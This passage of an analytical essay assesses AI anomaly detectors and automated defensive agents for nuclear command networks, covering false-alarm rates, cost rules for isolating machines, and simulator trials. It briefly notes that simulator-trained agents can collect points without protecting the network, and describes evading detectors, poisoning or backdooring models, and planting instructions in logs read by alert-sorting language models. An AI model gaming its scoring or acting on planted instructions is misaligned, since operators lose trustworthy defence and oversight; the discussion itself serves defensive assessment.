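Suppose a command network has 100,000 events a day, a hundredth of the number in the larger example. If the network's regularity lowers the false-positive rate to one in 100,000, the detector raises one false alert a day, which an analyst can investigate properly. Canale's results support the idea that intrusions are easier to detect on smaller networks. When he multiplied the people and traffic in his simulation by ten, the share of attacks that one of his better systems found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62 to 32 per cent.

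Even so, precision could be poor. If an intruder caused ten hostile events in the command network in a year, the analysts would receive about 365 false alerts and at most ten real ones. The workload would be light, but after months of false alerts they might dismiss the first real one.

The first of two stronger reasons for doubt is that developers have few recorded attacks on such networks, perhaps none. As a result, they have to guess how many real intrusions a detector would miss, though they can measure its false alarms. Red teams can supply examples, but only of methods they think of.

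Crisis behaviour is probably the greater problem. When a government raises its alert level, backup command posts become active, staff work unusual hours and message traffic grows. A detector trained on peacetime activity would flag much of this, so false alerts would peak when officers had the least time to check them. Raising the detector's threshold during a crisis would reduce false alerts, but it would also let an intruder do more undetected when an intrusion is most dangerous. Developers can train the detector on exercises, which contain some of the same activity, but exercises follow a script and the people taking part know the crisis isn't real.

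### An experiment on a military data bus

The military networks with the most regular traffic are inside vehicles. MIL-STD-1553 is a standard for the data bus, or shared wiring, that connects computers, sensors and weapons in many military aircraft. The US Department of Defense first published it in 1973. The F-15, F-16 and F-35 all use it, and some versions of these aircraft can carry nuclear bombs. One computer, the bus controller, tells up to 31 others when to send or receive data, mostly on a fixed schedule. The standard has no way to confirm who sent a message.

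Stan, Elovici and colleagues (2017), in *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus*, built an anomaly detector for it. The team came from an Israeli university and an avionics company. Their software learns which messages appear, at what intervals and in what order. For a message *m₂* that follows *m₁*, it calculates

score = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁)

Here a low score is suspicious. If five messages always follow one another in the same order, each makes up a fifth of the traffic and is always followed by the same message, so every normal pair scores 0.2. A fake message inserted into the sequence creates a pair that never occurred in training and therefore scores zero. The researchers set the threshold at the lowest score of any pair in the training data, so in practice the detector accepts every pair that occurred in training and flags every new one.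 It works like a list of permitted sequences, which an engineer could inspect.

The team tested three attacks on real 1553 hardware linked to ordinary computers. One used idle moments to overwrite genuine data, another impersonated the bus controller, and the third flooded the bus with fake commands. After about four seconds of training, the detector flagged all 3,432 hostile messages and none of the 18,919 harmless ones.

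The researchers also had two recordings from a real system, lasting 68 and 83 seconds, with no attacks in them. False alarms fell to zero after about three seconds of training on the first and to nearly zero after five seconds on the second. These recordings are much too short to establish a useful false-alarm rate. A detector that averaged one false alarm an hour would have a 98 per cent chance of raising none in 65 seconds, but it would interrupt the crew of a ten-hour bomber flight about ten times.

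More fundamentally, the detector doesn't examine the data inside a message. Stan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who sent false coordinates in the right format at the right moment would probably escape it. They proposed two additional checks, one that recognises each device by its electrical signal and one that looks for implausible data, but had not yet tested either as part of the detector. *AnoMili* (2022), a later system for the same bus, combines anomaly detection with protection against fake senders.

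### Industrial control systems

The computers that run factories and power stations also follow regular cycles, and missile bases need similar equipment for power and cooling. Much research on these computers uses data from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore. Researchers there recorded seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, such as opening a valve or falsifying a water level.

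Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, trained a neural network on the normal days. It flagged about 68 per cent of the readings taken during attacks, and 98 per cent of its flags were correct. That precision is high partly because about 12 per cent of the test readings came from attacks. Together, these figures imply that the network wrongly flagged around 0.16 per cent of harmless readings, or roughly 140 a day at one reading a second in a plant that nobody is attacking. Many of these false flags would fall close together, so an operator could treat them as one alarm.

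Such a detector can examine physical values, which Stan and colleagues' software ignores, but it has to get them from a source the attacker has not compromised. Stuxnet replayed recorded normal readings while it damaged the Iranian centrifuges, so a detector that relied on those readings would have found nothing wrong. An independent sensor on the centrifuges might have detected the problem.

### Do the old objections to machine learning still hold?

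Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), asked why so few operators used the anomaly detectors that researchers developed. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. They added that errors do more harm than in most applications, that training data are scarce, and that normal traffic varies enormously. An analyst alerted to an unusual event also still has to work out what it means. They considered such systems very hard to test properly.

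The Sophos trial is the best evidence that machine learning can now be useful in daily operations, but it mostly fits their argument. The classifier recognises alerts that resemble earlier ones, which they thought machine learning did well, and it starts from a queue that other software has already filtered. About one in seven alerts in the Sophos data deserved investigation, compared with one in a million events in the invented network. Sophos's analysts also add new labels every day and see the reasons behind each score, which largely deals with the lack of data and explanation. A nuclear network with almost no known intrusions would have far fewer labels.

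New types of attack remain a serious problem. Canale tested his systems on ten types he wrote after tuning the rules. The share of attacks detected fell from 85 to 22 per cent for the tuned rules and from 97 to 30 per cent for the best combined system. This was only a simulation, but the drop is so large that a detector's score on familiar attacks is a poor guide to how well it would detect an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

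Sommer and Paxson's concern about testing has held up best. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026), who works for France's national cybersecurity agency, examined how researchers use two popular datasets. One dataset contains 58 days of records from a real network of about 16,000 machines, including logins by a red team. He compared six published detectors and found that each paper had used a different part of the data.

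Some of these choices made the results look better. One team removed randomly chosen users whom the red team had not compromised, which automatically reduced the number of false alarms. A real defender couldn't do that without already knowing who was compromised. Another team reported training on roughly the first 49 days, but the red team's activity ended on day 30, so the remaining days would have contained no attack to detect.

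The other dataset, a simulated network from DARPA, doesn't mark which events were hostile, so each team had to decide for itself. Three papers that used it reported different numbers of machines or addresses (621, 814 and 1,114). When Larroche retested three well-known methods under consistent rules, the results differed significantly from the published ones.

Research on industrial systems has a similar problem, because many papers count a whole attack as detected if the software flags a single moment of it. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that random scores can appear to match the best methods under this rule. Buyers should therefore ask how many false alarms a detector raises per day on their own network, and how many attacks it found at the same setting.

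### The evidence from nuclear organisations

The real network in Larroche's study belongs to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear warheads. Its records are probably the closest thing to a public test on a nuclear organisation, though they come from a general computer network, not NC3. Canale tested his systems on about a billion login events from these records. With no more than ten false alarms a day, they found the red team's activity only once. The test was harder than his simulation because he had only one kind of log and no list linking people to devices. Defenders of a real nuclear network could supply more kinds of log and such a list.

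None of these experiments took place on a nuclear command network. Scharre and Depp mention progress in NC3 cybersecurity but give no detection rates, and the Army's accounts of its tools don't mention nuclear networks. If Strategic Command has measured how well any detector works on its systems, the results are probably secret. A new detector is also more software to protect, and Reiner, in *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, warns that advanced AI brings its own vulnerabilities into NC3.

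The most informative test would probably be a red-team intrusion during a large nuclear exercise, when network traffic is most like that of a crisis. It would show how many false alerts the detector raised and whether the analysts still noticed the real one. The Pentagon could publish the number of false alerts without revealing how the red team got in.

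## Deciding which defensive actions a machine may take alone

After a detector raises an alert, a person or a program has to respond, and some responses do far more harm than others if the alert is false. Many companies already automate part of the response with playbooks, which are fixed lists of steps that software runs when it recognises a known sign of attack. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) points out that playbooks isolate machines or reinstall their software without waiting for a person.

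### From recording an event to replacing software

| Response | Harm if the alert is false | Time to undo it | Could a machine do it alone on a launch-order network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record more detail | Uses some storage | Nothing to undo | Yes |
| Alert an analyst | Wastes a few minutes | Nothing to undo | Yes |
| Block one connection | One exchange of data fails | Seconds | Yes, if the data can take another route |
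| Isolate one machine | Everything that machine does stops | Minutes | Only if another machine can take over its work |
| Cut a network link | Every machine beyond the link loses contact | Minutes to hours | No |
| Replace software | A fault in the new version may stop the machine | Hours to days | No |

The last column is a judgement, and the answers could be more permissive for an office. The ranking isn't fixed either, because blocking a connection that carries orders can do more harm than isolating a whole machine.

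Some responses are stronger than an alert but milder than a block. The experimental defender in Du and Kiekintveld's *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), for example, can plant decoys such as a fake login service with a weak password. Decoys should suit a command network, because people there have narrow duties and are unlikely to touch one by accident.

Offices routinely disconnect suspect laptops, since the owner can borrow another one. Disconnecting a crew's computer from a launch-order network could break the "always" half of the always/never requirement, because a genuine order might arrive while the computer is cut off. If a detector raises one false alert a day and software takes a link down for an hour each time, the link works for 23 hours out of 24, or 95.8 per cent of the time. Strategic Command rates certain radio links to missile sites as unacceptable below 96 per cent, so one false alert a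 day would be enough to make a link fail that standard.

### When isolation is worth the risk

A comparison of expected costs gives a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the intrusion is real, C_intrusion the damage a real intruder would do if left alone, and C_outage the damage from isolating a healthy machine. Leaving the machine connected costs *p* × C_intrusion on average. Isolating it costs (1 − *p*) × C_outage, on the assumption that a machine with a real intruder would have to come off the network anyway. Isolation is therefore the better choice if

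p × C_intrusion > (1 − p) × C_outage, that is, if p > C_outage / (C_outage + C_intrusion)

The costs in this example are invented.

| | Office machine | Launch-order link |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an outage | 1 | 300 |
| Cost of an intrusion | 100 | 100 |
| Isolate if *p* is above | 1% | 75% |
| Response to an alert that is 47% likely to be real | Isolate | Stay connected and call a person |

The 47 per cent figure comes from the earlier example in which an independent second check filtered the alerts. When the second check shared some of the first detector's errors, only 0.9 per cent of the alerts were real, which is slightly too low to justify isolating even the office machine.

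Engineers can estimate *p* from tests, but somebody has to decide how bad an outage would be. *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. Deciding how much harm an hour without a launch-order link would do is a political problem of this kind, and a commander would have to be accountable for that estimate.

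### What the rule leaves out

The threshold of 75 per cent depends heavily on the assumptions. If an intruder on the link could do damage of 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 3 per cent. The outage might also do its full harm even when the intrusion is real, because an order could come while technicians are cleaning the machine. In that case isolation would never be worthwhile, since it would do harm of 300 to prevent damage of 100.

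Backup links also lower the threshold for isolation. If a backup has a 90 per cent chance of carrying any order that arrives, the expected harm from an outage falls from 300 to 30 and the threshold falls to 23 per cent, so the 47 per cent alert would justify isolation. The airborne command post provided such a backup during the 2010 outage in Wyoming. But software that judges each link separately might cut the main link and the backup within the same minute, for example after an update that made both look suspicious. Such software needs a separate rule never to cut the last working link.

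An attacker may also want the outage. Someone who can't break a link could imitate an intrusion so that the defence cuts the link. The alert would be correct, since there really is an attacker, but following the rule would cause the outage the attacker wanted. Limiting how many machines the software may isolate in an hour would reduce the damage, but it would also slow the response to a real attack that spread quickly.

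The biggest omission is probably the option of asking a person. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to check whether an alert is real, and an intruder does a tenth of its total damage in that time. At *p* = 47 per cent, the expected losses are as follows.

| | Office machine | Launch-order link |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | 0.5 | 159 |
| Ask an analyst first | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Do nothing | 47 | 47 |

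Asking an analyst first is by far the best choice for the launch-order link, but for the office machine it leads to about nine times as much harm as isolating the machine at once. The advantage of asking shrinks if the intruder works faster than the analyst or if the analyst accepts the system's assessment without checking it. In a crisis, an outage would do more harm because a launch order would be more likely. The threshold for automatic isolation should therefore rise in a crisis, even though analysts have the least time then.

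### How an attacker can mislead a detector

The rule's reliability depends on the estimate of *p*, which a clever attacker will try to lower. The simplest way is to use a stolen account at its usual hours to reach its usual machines, so that the activity looks normal. If the detector uses machine learning, an attacker who knows the model may also find small changes to an input that alter the model's output without altering what the input does.

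Developers can include such altered inputs in the training data, but this helps only partly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), an image classifier that Madry and colleagues trained this way recognised 87 per cent of ordinary test pictures but only 46 per cent of those altered to deceive it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack to each of nine published defences and defeated six completely and one partly. These figures are for images and may not carry over to network traffic, which is harder to alter freely because it still has to work. Even so, a defence has not been seriously tested until someone who knows its design has attacked it.

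The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that attackers can also poison a model's training data or tamper with its code to create a backdoor, a hidden flaw they can trigger later. Language models that sort alerts have a related problem, because attackers may be able to plant instructions in the logs these models read.

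The usual countermeasures are to control who can add or label training records, keep signed copies of the records, and compare each new version of the detector with an older one. Checking only a sample of the records may miss an attack, because it may take only a small number of poisoned ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though they made up a minute fraction of the largest model's training data.

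Intruders can change their behaviour slowly to evade a detector that keeps updating its baseline. Suppose a detector compares each week's traffic with the previous week's and flags any rise above 10 per cent. An intruder who copies 5 per cent more data each week never triggers it, but after a year the weekly amount has grown nearly thirteenfold. Comparing traffic with a fixed reference from a year ago would reveal this, but it would also flag legitimate changes since then. Keeping suspicious events in memory for longer likewise produces more false alarms, as Canale's simulation showed.

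An automated defender is itself a target. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, an earlier report from a Georgetown University research centre, says such agents must be protected against theft and compromise. Experiments often leave out this requirement. Du and Kiekintveld, for example, explicitly exclude attacks on their defender's own model.

### Defenders trained in simulators

Most research on automated response uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns to favour those that score well. Mistakes on a working network would be expensive, so researchers mainly use simulators. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* belongs to a series of public contests that began in August 2021. TTCP is a defence research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Defenders lose points when the simulated attacker makes progress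 and when they take some actions of their own, so a perfect score is zero.

Early scores for autonomous network defence looked excellent. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning entry that played 1,000 games against each simulated attacker. It lost 10 points for every step in which the attacker held the operational server, yet against the more damaging attacker it lost only about 8 points on average per 100-step game. The paper concludes that on average the attacker never captured that server. The average doesn't rule out occasional disasters, because a capture lasting ten steps in one game out of 100 would lower it by only one point.

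In the fourth contest, several cooperating agents defend a larger network. Rice and colleagues tested the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and closely reproduced their published results, with average losses of 191 and 131 points. When they changed the attacker to explore less and spend more of its time doing damage, both defenders lost about six times as many points.

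The audit also found problems that the scores don't show. Only 46 per cent of the machines that KEEP restored needed restoring, by KEEP's own criterion. After repairing faults in the training program, Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three different random starting points, and the final versions lost between 190 and 317 points. Approval of one trained version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the developers train both the same way.

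The simulator silently discards a command sent to an agent that is still busy with its previous action. Rice and colleagues added a supervisor, a set of fixed rules standing in for a person. The two defenders did 25 and 28 points better when the supervisor held its commands until the agent was free than when it sent them at once. Against the more damaging attacker, the gains were 173 and 316 points. An officer who orders an automated defence to reconnect a link would need confirmation that the order had taken effect.

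### Britain's programme

Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) ran for four years until March 2025. The Ministry of Defence hoped for "'Full Auto'" defence of military platforms that carry no cyber specialists. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) from Frazer-Nash, the engineering company that led Track 1 for the ministry, puts the research funding at more than £20 million across more than 100 tasks.

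*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes six of the projects. In one, agents defended a simulation of the computers that control a ship's propulsion and cooling water. They could contain an infection, remove it or restore a machine to working order. Pairs of agents won more than 95 per cent of the time even when they received only 75 per cent of the alerts, while single agents rarely won. This is useful evidence that paired agents can tolerate a faulty detector, but an intelligent attacker would try to suppress the most important alerts, which is harder to withstand than random loss.

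In an earlier and simpler test, a learning agent beat fixed rules, written with an experienced specialist, in only about half of the cases, but it adapted to a mistake in the network's configuration that the rules had missed. Another agent faced a real attack on a small physical testbed with sensors, a robot and office computers, and its responses were comparable to a human defender's.

The programme later moved one defender onto a close replica of a Royal Navy ship's control system. Frazer-Nash's newsletter called this "what we believe to be a world first", and Frazer-Nash (2025) later advertised a "world-first demonstration" without the qualification. A navy can't learn from a contractor's description of a demonstration how often the defender would shut down a healthy pump.

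ARCD also tried language models, which don't need training for each network. A team of them lost 125 points in a simulation where a reinforcement-learning agent lost 273. But the models' actions were often unpredictable or inappropriate, which, according to the newsletter, limits their use where the risks are high. Newer models would probably score better on average but might still make the occasional strange decision.

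### What failed outside the simulator

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists to explain why skills learned in simulators transfer badly to real networks. Some simulators show the defender which machines are compromised, which no real monitoring tool can do reliably. Many make attacker and defender take turns. If the simulation contains no ordinary users, an agent can learn to stop attacks by disrupting everybody's work. An agent may also find ways to collect points without protecting the network.

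Measured results support this. According to Du and Kiekintveld, the first report on the simulator used in the CAGE contests found that defenders succeeded only 66 per cent of the time when moved to a matching network of virtual machines. Hicks and colleagues report "some success" in transferring an ARCD agent to a more realistic system, after a lot of engineering. In a contest run by CSIRT-MU, the computer security team of a Czech university, only one team's learning agent completed at least three scenarios with a score comparable to a rule-based agent's. The learning agent used a language model to make decisions and borrowed some of the rule-based agent's code.

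A Swedish test is probably the most informative for nuclear networks, because its scoring heavily penalised lost service. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) built a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated office workers and ran an automated attacker in it for two hours at a time. The defender could isolate a machine or switch it off. A guided attacker targeted one payroll computer, while an exploring attacker took whatever it could. Lower penalty scores are better.

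| Defender, with office workers present | Guided attacker: intrusion cost | Guided attacker: disruption cost | Guided attacker: total | Exploring attacker: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rules | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learning agent | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learning agent trained with false and missing alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
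| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Every automated defender stopped more of the guided attack than the people did, but doing nothing led to a lower total penalty than using any of them. The automated defenders reacted to harmless activity by office workers and took healthy machines out of service. The researchers had given them no command to reconnect a machine, so each mistake kept adding to the penalty. Only five people took part, three against one attacker and two against the other, so the human scores are rough. Still, against the exploring attacker, the people's total penalty was a third of the best automated defender's.

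Training on imperfect alerts more than halved the learning agent's losses against the guided attacker, which suggests that some of the problem can be fixed. Other recent work tries to reduce the retraining needed whenever the network changes. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reused one trained agent on parts of a network that differed in size and layout. Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender directly on eight virtual machines running real software. After three days of training, its losses were about half those of two standard methods. But both attackers it faced followed scripts, and a command network would have far more than eight machines.

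Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning, but governments are moving towards more independent agents. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a British programme for AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC imagines attacking and defending agents that find and fix weaknesses "without necessarily needing human intervention".

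### What an assessor should require

An assessor should first check that the monitoring equipment can't alter the traffic it observes. One-way hardware can guarantee this, but it also prevents the monitor from sending the commands needed to isolate a machine. Any automatic response therefore needs a separate device that accepts only a short list of commands, whatever the AI requests. DIGIT reports that in August 2026 the NCSC similarly warned organisations not to rely only on written instructions to an AI agent, and recommended technical limits as well.

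If the case for automatic isolation depends on two detectors agreeing, different teams should have built them, using different data and software. The assessor can test whether the detectors' errors are independent by comparing their false alerts on the same traffic. If each detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 and the errors are independent, both should flag the same event only about once in a million harmless events. A much higher rate means that they share a weakness.

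Each automatic action should be reversible, and someone should have practised reversing it. For a launch-order link, the safest arrangement may be a short isolation that ends by itself unless a person extends it, so that a crashed defence program can't leave the link cut. That would let a patient intruder back in, but the pause would give analysts time to investigate. Crews also need a manual fallback that doesn't depend on the isolated network, such as a separate radio and printed procedures, and they should use it regularly. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports the NCSC's advice that organisations keep a way to "pull the plug" on an AI agent that misbehaves. On a nuclear network, the assessor would have to confirm that shutting the agent down leaves the links working.

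Red-team tests should include attempts to deceive the detector and to provoke it into cutting links. Even if a defence detects every intrusion in a test of 30, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than about one in ten similar attacks. The rate of wrongly cut links is easier to measure, because testers can replay harmless traffic thousands of times. About 3,000 independent trials without an error would support, with the same confidence, a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000.

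Finally, the staff should take part in drills in which the AI sometimes misses an intrusion and sometimes recommends cutting a healthy link. Automation bias makes some of them likely to accept these mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The drills should also include correct warnings, because officers who have only practised with a faulty AI might ignore it when it finds a real intruder. In a tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran, players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines.
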